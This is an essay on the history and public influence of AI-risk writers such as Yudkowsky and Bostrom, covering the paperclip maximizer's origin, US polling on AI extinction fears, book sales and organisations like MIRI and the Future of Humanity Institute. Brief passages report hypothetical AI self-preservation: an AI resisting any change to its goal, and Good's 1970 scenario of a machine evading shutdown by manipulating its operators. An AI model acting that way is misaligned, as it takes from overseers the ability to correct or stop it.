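The earliest known mention of a machine that turns everything into paperclips is Yudkowsky's, although Bostrom usually gets the credit. On 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky told the Extropian list that hostile AIs would disturb him less if he expected them to be more than "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom presented his version more than four months later, in a paper at a conference in Germany held between 28 July and 2 August, and had put the paper on his website by 5 August. However, speakers usually submit their papers well in advance, so Bostrom might have written his before March.

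Yudkowsky believes he had the idea first. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message in which he described it, but no one seems to have found one.

In his paper, Bostrom used paperclips to show that an AI needn't have human motives. It might care only about paperclips and resist "with all its might" any attempt to change that. He also described how a well-meaning team of programmers might accidentally create such a machine by making a big mistake in designing its goals.

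Yudkowsky has since said he meant something else. According to LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, his point was that even if people gave an AI a perfectly good goal, its internal processes might produce a different one that would look arbitrary to us. He had in mind tiny molecular shapes that happened to resemble paperclips. The site's preferred term is now "squiggle maximizer", which doesn't suggest actual paperclips.

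To prevent a disaster caused by a badly chosen goal, programmers can try to choose more carefully. But if the machine ends up with a goal that nobody gave it, a better choice won't help, and they have to find out how training shapes its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares made this second problem central to their 2025 book.

But the line from March 2003 doesn't contain this lesson either. In the same discussion Yudkowsky mentioned a theoretical design for a machine that would be hostile, extremely effective and not conscious. He seems to have been arguing that whatever replaced humanity might have nothing of value in it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both found a memorable object for a worry that was already decades old. Good had said much the same as Yudkowsky in 1970, when he imagined machines carrying on a complex society after human extinction with "no one there to be interested". Williamson's robots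 of 1947, which follow a benevolent order to a terrible result, come close to Bostrom's version.

LessWrong has credited the paperclip machine to different people over time. An old version of the site's wiki says that Bostrom described it first, in 2003. A later LessWrong text traces it to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky. An editor then changed the origin to Yudkowsky's message to the Extropian list. By February 2004 Yudkowsky was mentioning paperclips on another mailing list, in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, as if readers would know what he meant.

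The press credited Bostrom with the paperclip maximiser. Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control* reprints a 2016 article from The Economist that introduces it as his thought experiment. The following year the designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a free game in which the player makes and sells paperclips and buys improvements that automate production. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* traced the thought experiment to Bostrom's 2003 paper. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, which called Bostrom a "court philosopher" to billionaires, traced it to *Superintelligence*.

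Journalists had an obvious reason to credit Bostrom, because he had published the example in a paper and then a bestseller, both with Oxford's name attached, and they could look up the passage. Yudkowsky's remark was one line in a mailing list archive. The two men deserve nearly equal credit for framing the example, but Bostrom did much more to popularise it. Lantz also deserves some credit for spreading it, because his game got people to spend hours playing the role of the machine.

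### Would somebody else have had the ideas?

Citations, acknowledgements and old emails are good evidence that people were in contact, and sometimes that one borrowed from another, but they don't show much about what would have happened without that contact. Bostrom and Yudkowsky may have written about paperclips within months of each other because they had been talking, or because anyone looking for a harmless and pointless product might think of paperclips.

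Muehlhauser hoped his timeline would help people judge how often such ideas arise independently, and some pairs in it suggest independent invention. In 1966 the novelist Dennis Feltham Jones and a writer named Cade both described rival powers building superhuman computers and losing control of the world to one of them. Von Neumann came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1949, ten years before Good, when he said that above a certain level of complexity machines could go on producing more complex machines in an "explosive" way. Independence is less clear in other cases. Good worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, so his version may owe something to their conversations.

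Many people worked out that superhuman machines might take over, so somebody would almost certainly have made the argument again without Bostrom or Yudkowsky. It is less certain that somebody would have put the whole case in one book, including the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and the treacherous turn.

Another statement of the argument might not have found an audience either. In 1970 Good explained why people couldn't rely on switching a dangerous machine off. The machine could recommend well-paid operators who were too old to worry about losing their jobs, replace them with robots, and have its opponents ridiculed. He proposed an association to study the problem, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. Twenty years after that date, Yudkowsky founded his institute to build the kind of machine Good had warned about.

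## Whether the general public learned of it from them

Good never found a large audience for his warning. Bostrom says in the publicity for *Deep Utopia* that his earlier book *Superintelligence* "sparked a global conversation on AI". Yudkowsky wanted a large audience too, and he and colleagues at MIRI announced *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public".

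Many people now worry that AI could lead to catastrophe, at least in the United States, where pollsters have asked about it most often. But very few of them can have got the idea directly from a book, and most probably wouldn't recognise the authors' names.

### How many people a bestseller reaches

Publishers have called several of these books bestsellers without saying how many copies they sold, so we have to use other books for comparison. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so a book needs about 2.7 million American readers to reach one in a hundred of them directly.

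Hardly any book reaches more than a small share of US adults in a year. Rebecca Yarros's fantasy novel *Onyx Storm*, one of the biggest successes of 2025, sold nearly 1.7 million print copies in the US, according to Publishers Weekly's *Print Book Sales Rose Slightly in 2025*. If a different adult bought each copy, it reached about 0.6% of US adults. Serious nonfiction sells far less. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk was the country's top-selling title for a week in September 2023 with just over 92,000 copies, or one for about every 2,900 adults, according to Publishers Weekly's *Elon Musk Can't Make Book Sales Better Either* (2023).

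Yudkowsky and Soares were aiming for a smaller audience. Their publisher said 20,000 advance orders would be a big deal, which is one for every 13,500 US adults. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave away 1,000 e-books to mark the book's first anniversary, or one for every 270,000 US adults.

A much more generous estimate is still small. If *Superintelligence* had sold a million copies in the US alone and three people had read each copy, it would have reached about 1.1% of American adults. Sales that high seem very unlikely for a book that came 17th on a monthly science list. Some of those readers would also have given up on it, since even Krueger, who thinks the book did a lot of good, calls it bone-dry.

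Print sales don't include e-books, audiobooks or talks, and Yudkowsky's essays and Urban's cartoons were free online. The number of people who have read or heard something by one of the four could well be several times larger than book sales suggest. But it would still have to be enormous to explain why around half the country is worried.

### Who the public has heard of

Pollsters seldom ask people whether they have heard of any of the four, but David Moss and Jamie Elsey of the research group Rethink Priorities asked about Bostrom in a survey of 6,130 Americans in April 2022, reported in *How many people have heard of effective altruism*. They showed people lists of names and asked which they recognised. About 20% said they had heard of the writer and podcaster Sam Harris, 11% of the philosopher Peter Singer, and only 2% of William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. Moss and Elsey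 put Bostrom among the "less generally well known" figures connected with that movement, most of whom were recognised by fewer than 5% of people.

Even those percentages are probably too high, because people like to seem well informed. About 5% of the respondents claimed to know at least one person whom the researchers had made up, and Moss and Elsey excluded these respondents from the results. People who could explain effective altruism were much more likely than others to know of Bostrom. Eight years after the book that he says began a global conversation, he was known to a small circle of people with related interests.

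The survey came before ChatGPT, and Bostrom may be better known now. But more recent polls show that even heavy news coverage brings little fame. In *My hobby*, a blogger at nablatheta describes paying a polling company to ask Americans unusual questions, including who certain people were and what they were known for. Of those polled, 91% could identify Musk and 36% could identify Altman, whom a further 5% took for a musician, an actor or a congressperson. Only 7% could identify Geoffrey Hinton, who had by then left Google with a widely reported warning and won a Nobel Prize. The figures are hard to check because the polling company's terms forbid naming it alongside its results.

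Recognition rates are much lower when people are tested than when they report their own familiarity. Verasight, a survey firm, asked 2,000 adults in April 2026 for their opinion of several technology executives. Its *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports that 31% said they were not familiar with Altman. This implies that 69% were, nearly twice the share who passed nablatheta's test. Another 24% had neither a favourable nor an unfavourable opinion of him, which is an easy answer for people who only recognise his name. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) reports lower figures for Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Half the respondents had not heard of him, and only a quarter had a favourable or unfavourable opinion of him.

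Companies are easier to recognise than people. When Caltech researchers surveyed registered voters in March 2026, at least 92% had heard of each of the five biggest technology firms. Fewer had heard of the AI companies, and 1.8% claimed to know Moros, a firm the researchers had invented.

The four writers are obscure, as intellectuals usually are. Research!America's *Can you name a living scientist?* (2026) describes a poll in which 2% of adults named Roger Penrose, who has a Nobel Prize in Physics and has written several popular books. Probably not many more people could identify Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Kurzweil might be better known, after decades of television appearances and magazine covers.

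The writers' vocabulary isn't widely known either. In 2024, nablatheta asked 38 people at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, what "AGI" stood for, and only 24 knew that it meant artificial general intelligence.

The four writers may still have influenced the public. Most people who know that smoking causes lung cancer couldn't name a scientist who helped to establish it. But this evidence does rule out the simple explanation that people are worried because they have read or listened to one of the four. In nablatheta's polling, 57% of Americans were worried about losing control of AI. Even if everyone who could identify Hinton was among them, half the country would be worried without knowing who he is.

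### What changed after the books came out

Another way to test the writers' influence is to see whether worry rose after their books appeared. We can't use polls to do this for Drexler and Kurzweil, because their main books came out too early. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024) lists 45 surveys that its compilers considered good. The earliest is a Monmouth University poll from 2015, by which time *Superintelligence* was out and Hawking, Musk and Gates had publicly warned about AI.

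Fast and Horvitz studied thirty years of the New York Times and found that coverage of AI increased sharply from 2009, and that worries about losing control of AI grew later. The increase in coverage began five years before Bostrom's book, so the book can't have caused it. It began four years after Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which is slight evidence of his influence, but journalists had plenty of other reasons to write about AI. The growth in worry fits the timing of Bostrom's book better, though it also fits the timing of Musk's and Hawking's warnings.

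Monmouth repeated several of its questions in January 2023, so we can at least see what happened between the two polls:

| Monmouth's results | 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence | 44% | 55% |
| Expect AI to do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
| Expect AI to hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |
| Expect AI to hurt people's quality of life | 54% | 56% |

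The 2023 poll had 805 respondents, so its results could easily be off by three or four points, and the small changes are not evidence of a change in opinion. The 11-point rise in the first row is harder to explain by chance. Americans had become more worried about the particular danger that Bostrom and Yudkowsky write about, but not gloomier about AI in general.

This is the best polling evidence that somebody spread the idea of AI catastrophe during those years, but it doesn't show who did. ChatGPT had come out two months before the second poll, and 60% of the respondents had heard of it or something similar. Chatbots may have made superhuman AI seem more plausible without making people expect worse from AI overall. Musk had also been repeating his warnings, and he was far better known than any of the writers.

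Yudkowsky's 2023 campaign and the warnings from Hinton and the Center for AI Safety that spring came too late to explain the rise. More than half of the public was already uneasy by then. Yudkowsky's older essays might have contributed indirectly.

A second pair of polls was taken before and after *If Anyone Builds It* came out. In the middle of 2025, nablatheta gave people a description of superhuman AI and asked whether it would ever be possible, and 25% thought so. When nablatheta repeated the question about six months later, the figure was 35%. The book may have contributed to the rise, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

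But ten per cent of American adults is about 27 million people. If the book had sold 100,000 copies by then, or five times the number of advance orders its publisher hoped for, each copy would have had to account for 270 converts. A few readers with large audiences could do that, but it seems more likely that people had simply been using AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI went from 26% in 2022 to about half in February 2026, and nearly four in ten now used it several times a day. (Pew removed a short introduction from the question about awareness in 2026, which might have affected the answers slightly.)

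### Why the polls don't form a trend

In October 2025, 53% of Americans in a Yahoo/YouGov poll thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. That is close to Monmouth's 55% from nearly three years earlier, but the similarity doesn't necessarily mean that the warnings in between made no difference.

Monmouth, however, asked people whether they were *worried*. You can sensibly worry about something you think is unlikely, which is why people buy fire insurance. Calling the destruction of humanity likely goes much further. If people meant both answers literally, fear had grown a great deal between the two polls.

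A poll from April 2023 is a closer match for the one in 2025. YouGov found then that 17% of Americans thought AI very likely to cause human extinction and 27% thought it somewhat likely, or 44% together. That would make the rise nine points. The wording still wasn't the same, however, and small differences in wording matter enormously on this subject, as other polls from the first half of 2023 show:

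| Month in 2023 | Pollster | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Public First | Risk that advanced AI causes extinction in the next hundred years | Median answer 1% |
| April | YouGov | Concern that AI could cause extinction | 46% concerned |
| April | Rethink Priorities | Likelihood that AI causes extinction within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| April | Rethink Priorities | The same, within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
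| May | Reuters/Ipsos | Whether AI could be harmful enough to risk humankind's future | 61% agree |
| June | Rethink Priorities | Probability that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median answer 15% |

The typical American's estimate of the risk this century was 1% in one survey and 15% in another. Public First offered six answers, of which 1% was the third lowest. People with no firm opinion may well choose an answer near the middle of the list because they assume it is normal.

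Answers also depend on whether the question sets a time limit. Rethink Priorities suggested that YouGov's April figure was so high partly because its question set none, so respondents could have been thinking of the very distant future. Rethink Priorities asked its own respondents about the next 10 or 50 years, and they could choose "only slightly likely" if they thought there was a small chance.

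How a poll describes AI also affects the answers. In 2023, Monmouth described it as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of people expected more good than harm. Less than three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Rethink also offered more answer choices, but it suspected that Monmouth's description had made its respondents think of hostile machines.

Polls can get different results even when they use the same wording. In June and July 2023, three pollsters asked people about the Center for AI Safety's sentence on the risk of extinction, and 55%, 59% and 70% agreed with it. The highest figure came from a poll of voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for caution, and earlier questions in that poll may have made people more alarmed.

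Polls conflict most on how AI ranks among possible disasters. In 2017 half the respondents to a Morning Consult poll agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the likeliest cause of human extinction from a list, and 4% picked AI, against 42% for nuclear war. It is easier to agree that AI is the greatest threat when the question doesn't mention others, such as nuclear war. Morning Consult's statement also closely resembles Musk's remark at MIT in 2014, so Musk may have influenced the pollsters as well as the public.

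Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed this research in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and warned that results depend heavily on question wording, the sample and the date. They drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies, but still listed among the field's main gaps a lack of good tracking studies, which repeat the same questions over time.

People's expectations about superhuman AI are just as unstable, which matters for judging Kurzweil's influence. *High-level machine intelligence*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports a 2018 survey in which Americans estimated when machines would do almost all economically relevant work better than a typical person. The median respondent gave a 54% chance of this by 2028. In earlier surveys, AI experts had put the date for a 50% chance at 2040 or later. The respondents' date was close to Kurzweil's 2029, which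 might suggest that his message had reached the public.

But in 2025, with just four years to go, only a quarter of nablatheta's respondents thought superhuman AI possible. We would expect more if people had absorbed his forecast. Part of the gap must come from the wording, but more likely, many people had no view about the date until somebody asked, and then produced a number. Rethink Priorities worried about this in its own polls and called such answers "pseudo-opinions".

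### How much people think about it

People may tell a pollster about a worry that plays no part in their daily lives, so Rethink Priorities asked how much they worried day to day about AI's effects on them or on society. In April 2023, a few weeks after Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, 72% said only a little or not at all, and fewer than one in ten said a lot.

Some respondents may have been embarrassed to admit that they feared extinction. The researchers checked by asking people to guess how many other Americans thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, because people who hide an unfashionable belief may still attribute it to others. The median guess was about 13%, slightly above the 9% who said they held this belief themselves, but people may just be bad at guessing.

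Rethink Priorities repeated the question about daily worry in early June. Between the two surveys, Hinton left Google and hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction. The share who worried a lot stayed at about 8%, and the share who worried only a little or not at all fell to 68%. With around 2,400 people in each survey, that fall is not much bigger than chance could produce. Some of the most famous people in AI barely changed daily worry with a month of headlines, so a book that reached far fewer people probably couldn't have changed it much either, at least directly.

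People still have other concerns about AI. In spring 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that people were more concerned than excited about AI, and connected their concern with work, politics, the military and data centres. Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to have made people experts. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 and described their knowledge as "broad, but not deep". Of those surveyed, 46% used AI tools at least weekly and 44% had used them very little or never.

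How high extinction ranks among people's worries about AI depends on the question. Among nablatheta's respondents, 57% worried about losing control of AI, 56% about losing jobs, and 70% about deepfakes and misinformation. Before seeing the results, nablatheta had expected loss of control to seem too strange and abstract to most people, but somebody had made it familiar to them by 2025.

### Learning the idea second-hand

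If the writers reached the general public, they did so mostly through other people. Musk's tweet about *Superintelligence*, for example, reached people who would never have opened the book, and nine in ten Americans can say who he is. The publicity for *If Anyone Builds It* similarly included praise from Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, whose audiences have little in common. It may help that neither political party has claimed the subject. Two-thirds of nablatheta's respondents didn't associate the risk of extinction from AI with either party, and the rest split evenly between the two.

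The clearest recent connection between these writers and the general public is through Jacob Coxon. In a September 2026 essay, Duncan tells readers that if they have only recently begun to worry about the end of the world, a resignation letter is probably the reason. Most of the essay is about the community that formed around Yudkowsky. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, describes the next step, a television interview in which Coxon told Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years.

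Cooper's viewers therefore heard a conclusion much like Yudkowsky's from somebody who had been in touch with Soares. We know of these links because the people involved have described them. We don't know how much what viewers heard shaped their opinions, since they may also have been influenced by relatives, films such as *The Terminator* or their own experience with chatbots. Nor do we know how much Coxon took from Yudkowsky's writing and how much from colleagues or from working on AI.

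The message also loses detail as it spreads, and a viewer can easily remember the five-year figure but none of the reasons for it. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, thought that Coxon was well placed to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed, but that some of his other statements were speculative or outside his expertise. He complained that the media too rarely make such distinctions.

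Polls about the 2023 pause letter give a rough idea of how much a short message can sway opinion. When YouGov first asked about a six-month pause, people had just read a message in favour, and 69% supported it. In its later versions support was 58% to 61%, and also showing people a short case against made almost no difference. Rethink Priorities toned down the description of the letter's supporters, mentioned that other technology leaders disagreed, and found 51% support. The polls used different samples, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the message. People who support a pause a minute after reading about one also may not support it a month later. In Young and Carpenter's experiment, reminding people of science fiction films hardly changed their opinions of autonomous weapons, which is another reason to doubt that a brief mention has much effect.

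Another way to trace the writers' influence is to look for their reasoning in what people say. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both argue that the hard part is getting a machine's goals right. In the Centre for the Governance of AI's 2018 survey, four years after *Superintelligence*, the public did not treat that as a priority and was more concerned about surveillance and cyberattacks. In 2021, according to AI Impacts' list, 67% of respondents to a survey for the Stevens Institute of Technology were concerned about AI becoming uncontrollable. That is closer to the writers' worry, but people could also have picked it up from films about robots, where it is a common plot.

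When Pew Research Center asked people in 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, though that was slightly more than the 6% who mentioned generative AI or language models. When nablatheta let people describe their fears in their own words, one asked how you would hide from a robot that was cleverer than humans and could see through walls. nablatheta thought this a shockingly accurate account of how hopeless a fight against superhuman AI would be, but the robot sounds more like one of Skynet's than like Bostrom's paperclip machine.

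## The organisations each writer built or joined

Few members of the public have read the four writers, so perhaps their lasting influence came more from the organisations they built or joined than from their books. An organisation can pay somebody to think about a problem for ten years, introduce them to useful people and give them a respectable affiliation. But it first needs money and staff, which may come from readers of its founder's work.

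| Organisation | Founded | Original purpose | Main backers | Size at its height | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | 1986 | Preparing people for nanotechnology | Members and private donors | A small staff | Active, with a wider range of subjects |
| Singularity Institute, later MIRI | 2000 | Speeding up the development of AI | Private donors, later Open Philanthropy | About 30 staff; spent $7.7 million in 2020 | Active, and campaigning to stop superintelligence |
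| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Studying big questions about humanity's future | James Martin, later Open Philanthropy | About 40 staff, just before the pandemic | Closed in April 2024 |
| Singularity University | 2008 | Teaching leaders about fast-changing technology | Google and other companies; course fees | Students from over 70 countries by 2012 | Active, as a business |
| LessWrong | 2009 | Teaching people to think more clearly | Singularity Institute, later Open Philanthropy and other donors | A small team and many unpaid writers | Active |

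Open Philanthropy was the foundation through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave away money.

### Foresight

Drexler founded the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson, then his wife, in the year *Engines of Creation* came out. The institute held its first conference on nanotechnology in 1989 and has awarded prizes for research in the field since 1993. It also wrote the safety guidelines that Kurzweil used in his reply to Bill Joy.

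Foresight gave Drexler's readers somewhere to meet, but no university backed it. When governments began spending heavily on nanotechnology, most of the money went to chemists and materials scientists who had no interest in assemblers. Peterson kept running Foresight after Drexler left and his fame faded, and it now supports work on AI safety, among other subjects.

Drexler later joined Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and stayed until it closed. The institute's *Archived Papers* lists his 2019 report on superintelligence and a 2021 report on a language for intelligent machines. Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, credits Drexler in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* with pioneering "exploratory engineering" there. This means using established physics to work out what a technology could do before anyone can build it. The credit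 slightly overstates Oxford's role, since Drexler had already done this in 1986.

### The Singularity Summits

Yudkowsky started the Singularity Institute with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. From 2006 its most public activity was the Singularity Summit, a yearly two-day conference with about 25 speakers. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists all four writers as speakers at the first one, at Stanford. Bostrom spoke about AI and existential risks, Drexler about nanotechnology, and Kurzweil and Yudkowsky about how the singularity might unfold.

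Kurzweil drew the audience by appearing at every Summit from 2006 to 2012 and promoting the event to readers of his website. The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012) called it the "premier event on cutting-edge technologies". The institute did much of the organising, and in return Yudkowsky could address hundreds of people who had come to hear about progress. In one 2007 talk he distinguished three ideas that people were calling the singularity: Kurzweil's accelerating change, Vinge's horizon beyond which nobody can predict, and Good's intelligence explosion. He then gave another on friendly AI.

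Most talks at the Summits had little to do with catastrophe. The 2012 speakers covered personal genomics, viruses and the history of violence, and only a few of their titles suggest a talk about AI going wrong. The audience of about 800 was also much smaller than Kurzweil's readership. But some of the people there soon became influential. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded DeepMind and met Peter Thiel. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who later became a large funder of AI safety, spoke in 2011 and 2012.

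### How Kurzweil's and Yudkowsky's organisations separated

In December 2012 Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded, bought the Summit. It also bought the Singularity Institute's name and web address (Singularity University, 2012). Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, said that the word "singularity" had broadened in meaning since 2000 and that a new name would prevent confusion. The institute became MIRI in January 2013.

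Singularity University, a business built partly on Kurzweil's optimism, planned to expand the Summit to match its courses, which included energy, medicine, entrepreneurship and design as well as AI. The institute put most of what Singularity University paid into a separate fund for a friendly AI team, which would research how to prevent a disaster.

The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* told supporters that the institute had "largely focused on movement-building" for twelve years and could now turn to research because enough qualified people were available to hire. The institute had already made the Center for Applied Rationality a separate organisation.

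MIRI later described those years differently, writing in a fundraising appeal that its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 had been technical research (MIRI, 2025). Both accounts come from appeals for donors to fund a change of direction, so each may exaggerate how different the past had been. The earlier account fits the Summits and LessWrong better. If it is right, the institute spent its first twelve years mainly spreading Yudkowsky's ideas and finding people who might work on them.

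### Singularity University and Google

Singularity University runs courses for executives, entrepreneurs and students, but it isn't a university in the usual sense. Its first campus was at a NASA research centre in California. NASA's announcement named the centre's director, Pete Worden, among the founders, alongside Kurzweil and the space entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. NASA (2009) then clarified that its own staff had not founded the organisation.

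Kurzweil's organisation, Singularity University, had richer backers at the start than the other three writers' organisations did. Pueyo lists Google, Cisco, Nokia, Autodesk and Genentech among its corporate founders. An archived encyclopedia article, *Singularity University*, records that Google gave $1.5 million annually but later ended the grant, and that the organisation began converting into a private company in 2012.

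Singularity University also bought two news sites. Singularity University (2012) announced the purchase of Singularity Hub, which covered technology, a few weeks before the Summit deal. In 2019 it bought Futurism, which Singularity University (2019) credited with an audience of 10 million. MIRI had no media operation on this scale.

However, the audience mostly learned about opportunities. According to its press release, the Summit would teach leaders about the "disruptive implications and opportunities" of new technology and help them innovate. Pueyo suggests that the whole enterprise can be seen as an attempt to hasten the singularity. That is his interpretation, but helping companies adopt AI faster is closer to hastening the singularity than to warning people about it.

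Kurzweil joined Google as a director of engineering in 2012. The job gave him a respectable position at one of the companies most likely to build advanced AI, and journalists could introduce him as a Google executive as well as an author. But many other people at Google have the same title, and his hiring is better evidence that Google respected his reputation than that he changed the company's direction.

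### MIRI's change from research to warning

MIRI's early budget was small. Its winter 2012 fundraiser aimed for up to $230,000, half of it from donors who had promised to match other gifts. In the summer of 2015 it raised $631,957 from 263 people, in what Soares (2015) called its biggest fundraiser to date. *Superintelligence* and Musk's warnings had appeared between the two fundraisers, so Bostrom's book, as well as Yudkowsky's essays, may have helped bring in the extra money.

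Larger donors came later, including Open Philanthropy, which in 2020 granted MIRI $7.7 million over two years. MIRI spent about that much in 2020 alone, and soon afterwards began to cut back its research. MIRI (2024) explained that alignment work, its own and other people's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now thought catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended the most advanced AI research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy change as the new top priority.

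The institute had gone from building a movement to doing mathematics and then back to persuading people, now governments and the public. By late 2025 about seven of its staff worked on communications, including Yudkowsky and Soares. Another team was drafting an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence and working out how inspectors could monitor AI chips. In 2026 MIRI added AI StopWatch, a news and analysis service.

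*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depended heavily on MIRI. The organisation reported in 2025 that it had spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book had earned, and that it did not expect to make money from sales. Without MIRI, Yudkowsky would probably still have found a commercial publisher, but he would have had fewer people to arrange interviews, write the long online supplement and talk to officials.

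In December 2025, three months after the book was published, MIRI tried to raise $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that individuals gave $1.8 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million. About 195 of the roughly 350 donors were new, but they provided only 38% of the money. The book may have won MIRI some new supporters who were less committed than the old ones, but an ordinary fundraiser after six years without one could have had the same result.

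Two large gifts in early 2026 mattered much more to MIRI's finances. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million, nearly three times as much as the December fundraiser. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. Moskovitz's foundation had supported MIRI long before the book, so the timing of his gift isn't enough to credit the book with it.

### LessWrong

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog that Bostrom's institute had helped start in November 2006. Unlike a book, the forum let Yudkowsky's readers reply to him and write their own essays.

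The institute used the forum to find talent. In its December 2012 newsletter, it advertised a list of more than 50 pieces of original research from the site, including work on logical uncertainty, which concerns how to reason about mathematical facts you haven't proved. It credited that work to Benja Fallenstein, whom it named in the same issue as one of four new research associates. It also thanked a volunteer, Ethan Dickinson, whose interest in rationality had begun with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. We can't tell how typical either of them was, but they show how somebody could go from reading Yudkowsky, or writing on his forum, to working for his institute.

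LessWrong became much quieter in the mid-2010s, when Yudkowsky and other leading contributors were posting less. A new team led by Oliver Habryka then rebuilt the site, and their nonprofit still runs it. The site no longer depends on Yudkowsky writing every day, but he and colleagues published their anniversary post about the book there in September 2026.

### Bostrom's institute at Oxford

In 2005 James Martin, an entrepreneur and writer on computing, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid to set up Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. According to Ough, people at the institute liked to say that the university had seated the two men together at a dinner and that Bostrom had talked Martin into giving the money. Bostrom says there was no single turning point. Martin already knew of him and had produced a documentary in which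 Bostrom appeared.

*Superintelligence* was nine years from publication, so the bestseller can't have attracted this money. Martin's school at Oxford gave the institute £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. At first this funding supported Bostrom and three other researchers. Sandberg recalls that they had to take on less relevant work to pay the bills and please the academics around them. Much of their early output was about the ethics of improving human abilities, such as memory.

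Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, but its chapter on AI grew until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence*. A study group at the institute discussed drafts, and people at a conference there in January 2011, where Hassabis spoke, received an early version. Stuart Russell gave the keynote at another Oxford conference in September 2013, ten months before the book came out. Bostrom might have written a book about AI without an institute, but he would have had less time for it and fewer experts to test his ideas on.

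The book then helped the institute raise money. From 2005 to 2016, its main backers were Martin's school, an insurance company and private donors, who gave roughly £4 million between them. Sandberg writes that funding rose substantially after the success of *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Deep learning was also making AI look more urgent by then, so the increase shouldn't be credited to the book alone.

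That money let the institute grow to about 40 staff, set up a team on AI governance in 2017 and begin a two-year programme for young researchers in 2018. Bostrom wanted to be able to let go of people who didn't suit the institute, so most staff received contracts of two or three years, and only about 30% of them were offered another. This presumably also produced a steady supply of former staff who took the institute's ideas elsewhere.

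Ough names Jan Leike and Paul Christiano among the people from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute who became important. Both helped develop the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the institute's administrator, became the first executive director of Martin Rees's centre at Cambridge. Allan Dafoe's governance team left Oxford in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI.

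The university's name helped too. At least eight of the institute's researchers received invitations to present their work to the British parliament. Equally able researchers at an independent organisation in Berkeley would have been less likely to receive them.

### Why Oxford closed it

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring or raising money, so much of the £13.3 million grant remained unspent. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The university said publicly only that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research". Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

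Former staff blame bureaucracy. Sandberg describes a joke unit, the Oxford, equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after the university and the funder had approved it. During the pandemic, the institute's forecasters had to give up a plan to expand their work because the university would have found it too hard to accept the money and hire outside programmers with it.

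But the institute had been difficult for the university to host. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's thinking but criticised his management, including his neglect of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that he and his colleagues did not put enough effort into university politics. The institute had also grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. The faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while the institute wanted ideas that might improve the world.

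These quarrels explain the closure better than Bostrom's old email does, since the hiring freeze began more than two years before the email became public. The scandal may still have made the institute harder to save. Staff told Ough that the university would not discuss the institute's future with them while Bostrom was suspended.

### Organisations or writing?

Bostrom founded his institute before he wrote his bestseller, and most of the money came after the book. Books seem to have mattered more in Kurzweil's case, because he had been famous for years before Singularity University was founded, and his name was a large part of its appeal. Yudkowsky's institute existed before nearly all his popular writing, but it stayed small until his essays had found readers and rich donors had taken up the cause.

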